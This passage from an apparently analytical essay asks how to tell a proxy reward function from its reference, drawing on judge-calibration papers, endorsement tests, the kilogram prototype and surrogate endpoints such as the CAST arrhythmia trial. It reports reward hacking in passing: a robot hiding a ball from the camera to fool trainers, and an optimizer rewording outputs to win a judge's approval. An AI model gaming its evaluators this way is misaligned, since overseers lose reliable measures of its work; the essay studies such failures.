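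All three still use the slower model. Peherstorfer and colleagues point out that replacing it entirely gives a faster result of lower and usually unknown quality.

They define a high-fidelity model as one that estimates the output as accurately as the task requires, and a low-fidelity model as one that estimates the same output less accurately. They add that the high-fidelity model "typically" takes more resources to run. So engineers choose their reference model for its accuracy, not for the resources it uses. Engineers can also usually say what accuracy means, because both models estimate the same physical quantity, such as the drag on a wing. Two AI judges, however, may disagree because they are grading different things.

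### Calibrating on a few costly labels

Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a small number of costly labels to correct a cheap judge. They evaluated five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. A cheap judge scored the answers, and GPT-5, at 16 times the price, served as the "oracle". They used a small sample of answers with both scores to fit a curve that converts a cheap score into an expected oracle score and never slopes downward. With oracle labels for 5% of the data, the converted scores ranked pairs of policies the same way as the oracle 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost. The average was 94% across all the settings they tried, which had different sample sizes and oracle labels for 5% to 50% of the data.

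The saving is large because one set of oracle labels serves all five policies. If labelling every answer from one policy with the oracle costs 1 unit, five rounds of cheap grades cost 5/16 and the 5% oracle sample costs 0.05. The total is about 0.36, compared with 5 for using the oracle throughout.

The conversion can fail for a policy that writes a different kind of answer. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend collecting a few oracle labels for each new policy and testing whether the average error is zero. For a deliberately unhelpful policy, the converted scores were 0.31 too high on average. In such cases they either recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score. Fifty labels could be enough for the test. If individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average would be about 0.04, so an average error of 0.31 would be obvious. The policy keeps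 changing during training, so a developer would have to keep repeating the test.

They also derive a square-root law for dividing a budget between cheap grades and costly labels. A simple version shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the uncertainty is $a/n + b/m$, where $n$ is the number of cheap grades, $m$ is the number of costly labels, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much uncertainty each source contributes. For a fixed budget, the best split is

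$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{b}{a}\cdot\frac{\text{price of a cheap grade}}{\text{price of a costly label}}}.$$

If $a = b$ and the price gap is 16-fold, she should buy one costly label for every four cheap grades, spending four-fifths of her money on labels. Buying very few labels can be a false economy. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, uncertainty about the conversion made up about 90% of the total variance with 5% oracle labels.

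This kind of calibration helps with measuring a policy more than with optimizing one. Because the curve never slopes downward, it can create ties between answers to a prompt but can't reverse the cheap judge's ranking of them. Someone who picks the answer with the highest converted score will therefore pick the cheap judge's favorite, or something tied with it, errors included. (A second version of the method also uses features such as the answer's length, and that version can change the ranking.)

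Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use gold labels to change which answer gets picked. A weighted sum of scores from several language models guides the choice, and the team fitted the weights on 200 questions with gold labels. On a set of school maths problems, the small model Qwen2-1.5B alone was right 44.1% of the time. Picking its answers with equal weights raised this to 56.0%, and fitted weights raised it to 66.0%, although the best simpler selection rule reached 63.2%. In another experiment, with multiple-choice questions about pictures, the team built an artificial proxy whose accuracy they could control. When its accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, its fitted weight turned negative because an answer the proxy favored was more likely to be wrong.

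These methods give a developer good reasons to keep consulting the costlier function, but each assumes from the start that the cheaper function should match it. GPT-5 is the oracle in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark because they gave it that role. The 99% figure measures agreement with GPT-5, so if GPT-5 and the cheaper judge share an error, the calibration would not correct it and the test would not detect it.

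### What the price leaves open

Cost is a good explanation for why a developer has two reward functions and optimizes the cheaper one, but it doesn't explain why she should believe the more expensive one. Optimizing a function inflates its scores, and this would happen to whichever one she trained on, regardless of cost. In the medical run, the judge used for training was both the cheaper and the weaker of the two, so the run can't show that cost matters separately from strength.

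Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, treat price and reliability as separate quantities. A judge $j$ charges $c_j$ for a grade, and its grades for answer $k$ vary with variance $\sigma_{k,j}^2$ around the correct score. For a fixed budget, the best judge for that answer is the one with the smallest

$$c_j\,\sigma_{k,j}^2.$$

A judge that costs 20 times as much as another is worth using only if its variance is less than a twentieth of the cheaper judge's. Otherwise, the developer could buy 20 cheap grades and average them. The best judge can differ from one answer to the next. Lee and colleagues note that a small specialized judge may be more reliable in some domains than an expensive general-purpose model.

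Their formula assumes that every judge is right on average, which they describe as an idealization. If the cheap judge gives every bulleted list 10 extra points, averaging 20 of its grades for a list doesn't remove those points. A costlier judge might not have that bias, but a higher price doesn't guarantee this.

Expensive measures can also be bad. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, warns that cost can lead people to measure what is easy, such as the number of lines of code a programmer writes, instead of how well the code performs. That is a reason to suspect cheap measures, but Manheim also complains that people often end up with metrics that are expensive, biased and unreliable at once, and lists cost separately from whether a metric matches the actual goal.

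Sometimes the exact function is the one that takes less compute. In the maths experiment by Wang and colleagues, the gold score is 1 if the answer has the correct number and 0 otherwise. Comparing two numbers takes almost no compute, whereas the scores from language models require running a model on every candidate. If the function that takes less compute were always the proxy, the gold score would be the proxy here.

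Availability is a better test than price for telling the proxy from the reference, but it also fails. A defender of the rule could argue for it on the grounds that answer keys exist only for problems somebody has already solved, so gold is still the function the developer can consult only rarely. But suppose a school has an answer key for every problem it sets, and a committee of three teachers who meet once a month to mark solutions by general impression. If the school wants correct answers, the key is the better guide, but the rule makes the committee the reference because it is available less often.

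Price cuts create another difficulty for the rule. If the costly judge dropped from $0.02 to $0.0005 a grade, it would become cheaper than the other judge and the two would exchange roles, even though both would give the same verdicts as before. Unlike a change in which function the developer trains on, a price change doesn't affect either score until she acts on it. Two teams could even assign opposite roles to the same pair on the same day if they had different discounts or if one had its own hardware.

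### Paying for what one already trusts

Someone might reply that a high price is evidence of quality, because people don't pay 20 times as much for a judge unless they already trust it more. On this view, the price is like a specialist's high fee, which suggests that patients have found the advice worth having.

If a developer knew only that informed buyers willingly paid more for one of two judges to do the same job, she should guess that it was the better judge. Price is weak evidence of quality for AI judges, though, because companies set one price for a general-purpose model that customers use for programming, translation and much else. A model may be expensive because it programs well and still be no better than a cheaper one at grading medical advice.

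To decide whether extra spending is justified, researchers look for other evidence. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) bases the decision to add another judge to a panel on whether labelled data support the more complex panel. Simple ways of combining the judges often captured most of the useful signal, although many of the differences were small. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) offers guidance, based on its experiments, on when a smaller judge can safely replace a larger one.

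If the reply is right, the developer would be trusting the costly judge for whatever reason led people to pay for it, rather than for its price, and she can ask for that reason directly. Perhaps her team has read the disputed answers and agrees with the costly judge, or patients did better when they followed advice it had scored highly. Either would be a reason to make it the reference, whatever its price.

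## Taking the function the designers endorse as the reference

One way to decide which function is the proxy is to take as the reference whichever function the designers endorse when the two conflict. The designers are the people who decide what the system is for and can change how they score it. For example, if they have read the disputed answers and side with one judge, that judge is the reference and the other is the proxy.

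People often answer vaguely when asked what they endorse, so it helps to ask the designers which function they would revise when the two disagree about a case. In this revision test, the function they would revise is the proxy, and the one they would leave alone is the reference.

Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* describes a trainer who rewards dolphins for each piece of trash they bring, so the dolphins learn to rip the trash into smaller pieces. Steiner's remedy is to inspect the whole pool before giving the reward. When the count of pieces and the state of the pool disagreed, the trainer gave up the count, and nobody would take the high count as evidence that the pool was cleaner than it looked.

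### Running the revision test

The developer needs answers that A and B score differently, but ordinary outputs include few of them. In the four-answer example, a sample of 100 answers from the base policy would contain only about two. She should therefore also sample answers from a policy optimized on A and a policy optimized on B.

For each pair of answers that the two reward functions rank in opposite orders, an evaluator shows the designers both answers and both rankings, without revealing which function produced which ranking. The evaluator asks which ranking they would want changed. They can also reject both rankings or say that they can't tell.

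The proxy is the function the designers would revise if both were equally easy to change. A team can retrain its own reward model but not a commercial judge that it rents. If it patches the reward model only because it can't patch the judge, the patch is weak evidence of which function it endorses.

When their two judges diverged, Yang and colleagues changed the rubrics that the cheap judge used in training and left the expensive judge's rubrics unchanged, which fits the names they gave the judges. Liu and colleagues instead rewrote the instructions of their "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, to stop it rewarding invented refusals. By the revision test, this made gpt-oss-120b a proxy and the team's own reading of the answers the reference.

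### Anscombe's shopping list

In her 1957 book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man has put margarine in his basket. The man has made a mistake in his shopping, and he corrects it by going back for butter. It would be absurd for him to change "butter" to "margarine" on his list instead. The detective should make that change on his own list, because his mistake is in the record. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains.

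The two lists can be identical word for word and differ from the basket in the same way. Someone who had the basket and one of the lists, but didn't know who wrote the list or why, could see the mismatch but couldn't tell whether to correct the list or the basket. A developer who has only two sets of scores is in the same position, because she can't learn what role people have given each function by comparing the scores.

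The example also fits reward models trained on another model's labels. If a model is trained to reproduce $g$'s labels, it is like the detective's list, and $g$ is like the basket. If $g$'s labels are only evidence about some task, the two models are more like two detectives' lists of the same basket, and neither model has to match the other.

The shopper can also change his list for a good reason. He may see the price of butter and decide that margarine will do. He has then changed his mind about what to buy rather than corrected a slip, even though he crosses out the same word.

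### The prototype kilogram

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a single platinum-iridium cylinder, the international prototype. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures kept it in a vault near Paris, along with six official copies.

According to *Kilogram*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), most of the official copies gained mass relative to the prototype, by an average of about 50 micrograms (5 parts in 100 million) over 100 years. The weighings could equally mean that the prototype lost mass, and NIST thinks a combination of the two is more likely. But the prototype's mass was exactly 1 kg by definition, so officially only the copies had changed. If the conference of 1889 had chosen one of the copies as the kilogram, the same weighings would have counted as a loss by the prototype.

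To avoid wearing out the prototype, the bureau rarely used it and instead calibrated other countries' standards against working standards. In 2014 it compared these with the prototype again and found that the unit it had been passing on was off by 35 µg. The CIPM (2015), the international committee that supervises the bureau, noted that this change had built up over 22 years and that the bureau would update certificates issued from 2003 to 2013. *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, from Germany's national measurement institute (PTB), gives corrections that grow roughly linearly from about −4 µg for calibrations in 2003 to −35 µg for those in 2013. PTB then offered corrected certificates to some of its own customers. At every step, the institutes corrected the copy to agree with the standard above it, rather than adjusting the prototype to match.

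Independent evidence supported correcting the working standards in 2014. The six official copies had changed by only about 1 µg on average, relative to the prototype, since the previous comparison around 1990. The seven cylinders that had stayed in the vault still agreed with one another, while the ones in regular use had drifted. The evidence on the older 50 µg drift was much less favorable to the prototype, because most of the copies had moved in the same direction relative to it. Metrologists would have seen roughly the same pattern if the prototype itself had changed, but the definition still required them to correct the copies.

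In the 2014 work, the CIPM decided not to correct the published results of past comparisons between laboratories. People can regard a number as wrong and still leave it alone, so a developer shouldn't assume that her team endorses every score it has never fixed. The bureau also specified that the prototype had a mass of exactly 1 kg only after cleaning, which removed about 17 µg. A team that endorses an AI judge should be just as specific about the model version, the instructions and the rubric.

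The prototype eventually lost its role. The CGPM (2018), the treaty conference with authority over the units, redefined the kilogram from 20 May 2019 by fixing the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, at exactly

$$h = 6.626\,070\,15 \times 10^{-34}\ \text{J s}.$$

The prototype's mass was still 1 kg at that point, to within about 10 µg, but from then on scientists had to determine it by experiment.

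The Planck constant and the prototype kilogram exchanged roles in 2019. In 2015, after the 35 µg error came to light, the CIPM recommended that laboratories correct their measured values of the constant. If laboratories found such an error now, they would keep the constant fixed and correct the recorded mass of the prototype instead.

The CGPM made the change because it wanted units that were stable over the long term, consistent with one another and possible to realize in practice. None of these reasons implies that the prototype's mass had ever differed from one kilogram. Before 2019 that claim would have made no sense, because the prototype defined the kilogram. The prototype was a poor standard because it was a physical object that could gain or lose material, and the CGPM could say so without comparing it to a true kilogram.

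### How people want to be modelled

Steiner applies a similar idea to functions that model what people value. On his Relative picture, there are no True Values to decide between the models. He thinks the choice should instead look like learning how people want to be modelled, rather than deriving a model from principles that take no account of them. An AI system would behave badly if it modelled people in a way they disapproved of, or settled a conflict between two models of them in a way they didn't like.

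The viewer who asks for documentaries and watches quiz shows could take the revision test herself. She might say that she watches quiz shows when she is too tired to choose, so the function built from her viewing history should be corrected. Or she might say that she named documentaries because they sounded respectable, so the function built from her survey answers should be. Either reply settles which function to treat as the proxy, even though nobody has found out what she truly values.

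However, her reply is also evidence about her that somebody has to interpret. A system that takes her at her word will tend to side with the survey, which did the same, while one that goes by her behaviour may ignore the reply. Steiner accepts this circularity: "This is self-referential. I think that's acceptable." He thinks people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without having a deep justification for it.

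Whether the circularity does any harm depends on whether different starting points lead to the same correction. Suppose the viewer has also set her television to hide quiz shows after ten at night. Her behaviour then supports the survey too, so a system could start from either kind of evidence and make the same correction. Without such agreement, each function may simply come out as correct when it is taken as the reference, and her wishes about how to be modelled would not have settled anything. The developer would have to choose which evidence to start from. Steiner would probably say that this is all anyone can do, and the example of the shopper supports him, because the shopper doesn't need a second list to prove that the first one is right.

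### Repairing a reward function from people's preferences

In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built one-way correction into an algorithm, Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts with a reward function that a person has written and adds a learned correction, $c_t$:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \hat r_{\text{proxy}} + c_t.$$

In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current reward. It then pairs runs of this policy with runs of an existing policy and asks a person which run in each pair is better. Finally, it fits the correction to all the preferences collected so far by minimizing

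$$L_{\text{pref}}(\hat r_{\text{proxy}} + c) \;+\; \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\big[c(\tau_1)^2 + c(\tau_2)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\big[c(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big].$$

Here $c(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$, and $L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly the corrected reward predicts the person's choices. The second term keeps the correction close to zero for both runs in pairs that the original function already ranked as the person did. The third term keeps the correction close to zero for the run the person preferred in pairs that the original function ranked differently.

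For example, suppose the written reward is average traffic speed. A run in which cars block an on-ramp scores 9, an ordinary run scores 6, and the person prefers the ordinary run. The algorithm could fix this by raising the ordinary run's reward above 9 or by cutting the blocking run's reward below 6. The third term penalizes raising the ordinary run's reward, so the algorithm mostly cuts the blocking run's reward. This suits reward functions that go wrong by overrating bad behaviour, which is common in reward hacking. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over the rounds so that the algorithm can also correct other kinds of error.

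The written reward is the proxy because the algorithm can change it to fit the person's preferences but can't change the preferences. The equation for the correction doesn't determine which function is the proxy. If the repaired reward is the written one plus a correction, then the written one is the repaired reward minus the same correction.

The team tested the method in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and the tomato-watering world. Within the number of preferences they allowed, it matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from preferences alone. Another team's method, developed at about the same time, also learned a correction but didn't use the existing policy for comparison, and it did worse even with many preferences. For the revision test, this suggests showing designers the optimized policy's outputs next to some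 ordinary ones. In the insulin simulation, though, training on the repaired reward for longer than the team had trained during the repair eventually made the results worse.

The team simulated the human preferences in these experiments by generating choices from each simulation's ground-truth reward, with some randomness. The simulated person therefore already had a complete standard for correcting the proxy, which real designers may not have.

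### Designers who endorse neither function

When Liu and colleagues rejected their gold judge's verdicts, they had no better judge to replace it with. If designers would correct both functions, both are proxies, and the reference is whatever standard the designers use to correct them, such as their own reading of a sample of answers. One function may need fewer corrections than the other, which could be a good reason to use it but wouldn't make it the reference for the other.

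Designers may also side with different functions in different cases. Suppose they review 40 pairs that A and B rank differently, and side with B in 30 and A in 10. If the ten cases have nothing in common, the developer can reasonably treat B as the reference and attribute the exceptions to errors in B or mistakes by the designers. If all ten are about drug interactions, the designers endorse A on that topic and B on the rest. The developer can then decide which function is the reference and which is the proxy separately for each topic, or build a third function that uses A for drug interactions and B for everything else.

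Someone who looks hard enough will find a grouping that supports either function as the reference. The developer can guard against this by fixing the topics before she sees the designers' choices, or by checking a grouping she found later on new cases. Even then, the split may not follow topics. Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judges gave conflicting verdicts with and without a rubric, and a team could easily agree with every criterion in a rubric and still dislike the answers that satisfy it.

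### Designers and users who disagree

The streaming company may endorse the function built from viewing history because it keeps people subscribed, while the viewer endorses the one built from her survey answers. Each would correct the function that the other treats as the reference, so the revision test gives clear but opposite results for the company and the viewer.

The rule as stated uses the company's answer, while Steiner's version uses the viewer's, since she is the person the functions model. Metrologists don't have this problem with the kilogram because a treaty gives one conference the authority to define it, but streaming companies and their viewers have no such arrangement.

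Designers will often want to defer to someone else. A team building a medical model may want doctors to decide whether an answer is safe and patients to decide whether it is clear. The team then endorses the doctors' judgments about safety and the patients' judgments about clarity, so it should put the disputed cases to them.

If nobody defers, the developer has to say whose endorsement she used. Naming the endorser makes the claim accurate, because history is the reference for the company, but it only partly answers the objection. If the service is supposed to give the viewer what she wants, the company's endorsement gives her no reason to accept the result.

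### Endorsement that changes, or that the system influences

The 2019 change of standard was orderly because the conference announced the new definition in advance, gave its reasons and set a date. A development team can also change its reference in an orderly way if it records which function it endorsed when it evaluated each policy. Earlier results then keep their original reference, and anyone can rescore the old policies with the new function.

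The change is more worrying when the policy causes it. Steiner recalls an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball, and the robot fooled them by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. If a developer had run the revision test on those videos, the people watching would have wanted to correct any function that gave the trick a low score. The function the robot had learned to exploit would have become the reference. Steiner thinks careful human checking works, if slowly, while people understand what the system is doing, and "fails dramatically" when they don't.

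The developer can reduce this risk by asking the designers, before she trains anything, which function they endorse, or by asking people who have not spent weeks reading the policy's outputs. She can also give them information that the policy could not have influenced, such as the view from a second camera.

But she shouldn't simply hold the designers to their first answer. The answer y, which A rates highly and B rates poorly, might be a short, correct instruction to stop taking a drug. Designers who endorsed B at first could change their minds after asking a pharmacist, and they would be right to. The pharmacist's advice would support this change of mind, whereas a second camera would undo the one that the robot caused.

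The revision test works for mistakes of fact. It helps less if people's preferences form partly through using the system, as *Constructive Alignment* argues. Someone who has come to like flattering answers may know what the model is doing and still endorse it. The designers could compare her earlier endorsements with her current ones, but the test gives them no basis for choosing which to respect.

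### Does endorsement bring truth back in?

Designers endorse a judge of medical advice because they think it is right about the disputed answers, so "endorsed" may seem to mean the same as "believed to be true". By contrast, a conference can adopt a unit of mass without believing that it is correct, because any stable object of a convenient size could have served as the kilogram, provided that everybody used the same one.

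Designers do rely on beliefs about what is true, but these beliefs can be narrow. A team might correct A because it gave a high score to an answer that recommended a dangerous dose. The team can check the medical claim that the dose is dangerous. It doesn't have to believe that B scores every answer correctly, or that a policy with the highest possible score on B would be best. Yang and colleagues used their costly judge as the reference while stating that it was not ground truth.

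If the designers would correct A to agree with B, then B is their reference and A is the proxy, even if they are wrong and the dose later turns out to be safe. They would then have a reason to revise or replace B, just as the shopper can discover that he never needed butter.

Under this reply, the rule has less authority than it first appears to have. It identifies the function that a team treats as the reference, but a patient or regulator may ask why anyone else should treat it that way. The team then has to give its reasons. If its only reason is that B is closer to the true objective, its endorsement adds nothing, because nobody on the team has observed the true objective either.

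## Taking the better predictor of later outcomes as the reference

In the medical version of the four-answer example, the scores alone don't show whether A or B is right about answer y. Designers can read y and give an opinion, but they can also find out what happened to the patients who followed it. A was wrong about y if those patients did badly, and B was wrong if they did well.

Under another rule, the developer chooses an outcome that people can observe later, such as whether a patient recovers or whether a piece of code still works after six months in use. The function whose scores better predict that outcome is the reference, and the other is the proxy. The reference only has to predict the outcome better than the proxy does, so it may still predict it poorly.

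### Screening off

The simplest way to compare two predictors is by their correlations with the outcome. A stricter comparison uses screening off. A screens off B from an outcome $Y$ if B's score gives no further information about $Y$ once A's score is known:

$$P(Y \mid A, B) = P(Y \mid A).$$

Suppose A, B and the outcome are jointly normal. A correlates 0.8 with the outcome, B correlates 0.6 with it, and A and B correlate 0.75 with each other. The partial correlation between B and the outcome, which measures their remaining association among answers with the same A score, is

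$$r_{BY\cdot A} = \frac{r_{BY} - r_{AY}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AY}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}} = \frac{0.6 - 0.8 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.4375}} = 0.$$

Exchanging A and B gives $0.35/\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.4375}$, or about 0.66. So among answers with the same A score, a higher B score doesn't predict a better outcome, but among answers with the same B score, a higher A score predicts a much better one. B alone accounts for 36% of the variance in the outcome. A alone accounts for 64%, and adding B doesn't increase this.

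A and B can't each screen off the other if every combination of their scores is possible and the scores carry any information about the outcome. To see why, suppose they did. For every pair of scores $a$ and $b$, we would have

$$P(Y \mid a) = P(Y \mid a, b) = P(Y \mid b).$$

If $b$ is fixed and $a$ varies, the right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too. The chance of each outcome is therefore the same at every A score. The middle term equals the left-hand side, so it is also the same for every pair of scores. This means the scores carry no information about the outcome, which contradicts the assumption.

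The condition about combinations matters because, in the four-answer example, each function gives every answer a different score, so either score identifies the answer. Each function then screens off the other, even if A gives its top score to an answer that harms patients. The developer should therefore also check that higher scores go with better outcomes.

Often neither function screens off the other. When A, B and the outcome are jointly normal, A screens off B only if B's correlation with the outcome equals the product of A's correlations with B and with the outcome. If A and B correlated 0.5 instead of 0.75, B's partial correlation with the outcome, controlling for A, would be 0.38, and A's, controlling for B, would be 0.72. Their best weighted sum would correlate 0.83 with the outcome, slightly more than A's 0.8. A would still be the better predictor, but the developer couldn't attribute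 every disagreement to an error in B.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about takes years to observe. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as tumour size in place of survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires more of a surrogate than correlation with the "true" endpoint. A test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint.

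His main criterion is a form of screening off. Leaving out his notation for time, it requires

$$P(Y \mid S, x) = P(Y \mid S),$$

where $S$ is the surrogate, $x$ is the treatment and $Y$ is the endpoint. Patients with the same surrogate reading must face the same risk whichever treatment they received. The surrogate must also have some bearing on the endpoint, since otherwise a useless measure could pass.

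Whether a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion depends on the treatments being compared. He suggests that blood pressure readings might work for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, which can prevent heart disease in another way. He also shows how demanding the criterion is with a proposal to judge breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are almost never fatal, but narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her risk of death doesn't depend on whether she was screened. These requirements conflict, and Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea. A later review, *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, calls his main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

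A developer can apply the criterion to a scoring function by letting $x$ be the policy that wrote the answer. An answer that scores 9 should then lead to equally good outcomes whether it came from the base policy or from a policy trained to score well. Reward hacking breaks this condition. Even if neither of her functions meets it exactly, she can measure which comes closer.

### The arrhythmia trial

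Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, but nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did in survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild symptoms or none.

The investigators first tried the drugs on each patient. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 people had entered this phase by the end of March 1989, and one of three drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The investigators then randomly assigned only these patients to the active drug or a placebo, so a drug had already worked on the surrogate in everyone in the main comparison.

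After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients (7.7%) taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 (3.0%) taking a placebo. The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

If a given number of extra beats had carried the same risk with or without the drugs, suppressing the beats should have reduced deaths. Deaths rose instead, so the count of beats fails Prentice's criterion for these drugs, although it predicted death in patients who weren't taking them. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses this case to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is positively associated with the true outcome, but makes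 the true outcome worse. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking has nearly the same structure, with optimization in place of the drug.

The failure is specific to certain drugs and patients. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argues that doctors have wrongly extended the result to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial never studied. Similarly, a judge that stops predicting outcomes after heavy reinforcement learning may still predict them under best-of-*n* sampling with a small *n*.

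### Repeating the test on optimized outputs

A developer who compares two functions only on ordinary outputs is relying on the equivalent of untreated patients. Suppose that 40% of patients recover after answer w and 80% after answer x. Recovery after y and z could follow B's scores (50% and 90%) or A's (90% and 75%). The correlations between each score and whether an individual patient recovers would be:

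| Recovery follows | Base policy's answers: A | Base policy's answers: B | Equal mix of three policies: A | Equal mix of three policies: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's scores | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| A's scores | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

A third of the answers in the mix come from the base policy, a third from the policy optimized on A (always y) and a third from the policy optimized on B (always z). The better predictor is obvious with this mix, but with the base policy's answers alone, the two functions predict recovery about equally well in both cases, and she would need an enormous sample to tell which one predicts better.

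The ranking can also reverse, because thick-tailed noise can turn a high overall correlation negative among the top-scoring options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for such noise, under which safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. They conclude that tests on fixed datasets are insufficient for algorithms that change their own environment. Their result is theoretical and takes the goal as given, but a developer can substitute a later outcome for the goal.

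A reversal can also occur without hacking. Suppose A correlates 0.7 with the outcome, B correlates 0.6 with it, A and B correlate 0.3 with each other, and all three are normally distributed. If the developer keeps only the top tenth of answers by A, A's correlation with the outcome drops to about 0.37, while B's is still about 0.57. A looks like the worse predictor only because all the remaining answers have similar A scores. The chance of a good outcome at any given pair of scores hasn't changed. The developer can avoid mistaking this for hacking by keeping the base policy's answers in the comparison and checking, as Prentice's criterion requires, whether equal scores still lead to equal outcomes.

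She also has to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of who received it. If sicker patients tend to get longer answers, a judge that scores long answers lower will seem to predict recovery. Assigning patients to policies at random removes this problem, as it did in CAST, but some of them will then get advice from a policy that may have learned to write dangerous answers. She can run code on a test system and wait to see whether it fails, but for medical advice she may have to settle for doctors' predictions instead of actual outcomes.

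### A judge that matched its labels on a small set

Many evaluations of AI judges use people's labels in place of outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes tuning a judge of code quality on 15 software directories that senior engineers had scored. The judge matched the engineers' scores exactly on 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched exactly on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the judge kept its 12 matches from the tuning set, it matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

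The tuning had evidently overfitted the judge to its small sample, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Only the 15 tuning directories had human labels. A language model tuned to imitate the engineers had labelled the other 39, so some of the new disagreements may be that model's errors. Wahi points this out and admits that using these labels puts a language model in the position the paper argues against.

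Even 54 human labels would have been opinions rather than outcomes. In one of Wahi's examples, a service reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it. The judge gave its robustness 4 out of 5 and the human expert gave it 1. Both scores are assessments of the code, whereas the outcome would be whether the service crashed under sustained load. The expert was probably right, but measuring how often judges agree with experts can't establish that. Benchmarks such as HealthBench have the same limitation, because their scores are grades for answers, not records of what happened to patients.

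In another of Wahi's cases, an optimizer rewrote an agent's instructions so that its explanations used terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The judge's verdict may have helped predict whether the agent had done its job before the rewrite, but the rise in the pass rate didn't predict any gain in precision. The report is by one author and covers one production system with small test sets, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

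### The criterion problem

Everything so far assumes that the developer has chosen the right outcome. Psychologists who design tests for selecting employees have argued about this since at least the 1940s. They call it "the criterion problem", where a criterion is the measure of success that a test is supposed to predict.

The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes how the problem arose in the Second World War. To check its tests for choosing pilots, the US Army Air Force sent 1,311 applicants into training regardless of their scores. The tests were excellent as predictors of training results. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed training, compared with 23.9% of those in the highest.

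Navy psychologists then tried to measure success in combat. They asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not want beside them. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree, and the Army Air Force's studies of combat reached the same conclusion. Part of the reason may be that men with low scores had rarely become pilots, which would weaken the correlation in the same way as keeping only the top tenth by A. Another may be that the nominations recorded whom pilots trusted, which may not be the same as who flew well.

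Captain John Jenkins, who led the Navy work, wrote in his 1946 article "Validity for What?" that psychologists had learned that they had to produce criteria rather than simply find them, and that producing one can be as hard as producing a good test.

According to the National Research Council, criteria go wrong in two main ways. A criterion is contaminated if it includes things that aren't part of the job, and deficient if it leaves out things that are. Training grades, for example, may depend too much on verbal ability and leave out the handling of equipment. Either fault can make one predictor look better and another look worse. If a developer uses patients' satisfaction as the outcome and patients like long, friendly answers, a judge biased towards such answers will appear to be the better predictor, and the rule would make it the reference because of that bias.

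### Why should the outcome judge the other two?

An outcome gives each answer a number, such as 1 if the patient recovered within 30 days and 0 otherwise, so it is a third scoring function, $h$, and we can ask whether $h$ is itself a proxy. Suppose $f$ gives a low score to a drug that brings quick relief but damages the kidneys over several years. Recovery within 30 days will count against $f$, although $f$ may be right. The developer could switch to survival after five years, but that leaves out pain, and any other replacement raises the same question.

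In 1949 the psychologist Robert Thorndike called the end of this series the "ultimate criterion", meaning "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training" (quoted by the National Research Council). He considered it "very complex and never completely accessible" (quoted in the textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion*). The ultimate criterion is therefore much like the true objective, since every criterion that people can measure only approximates it. Bechtoldt (1951) writes that when selection happens in stages, the criterion at one stage can serve as a predictor for the next, and people call the last measure of success "ultimate". For example, training grades were the criterion for the pilot tests and could then have served as a predictor of combat performance.

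An outcome observed later isn't necessarily the reference. Prentice notes that researchers could use a later response as a surrogate for an earlier one that is hard to measure. For instance, a patient's memory of an operation comes after the pain but is only a stand-in for it.

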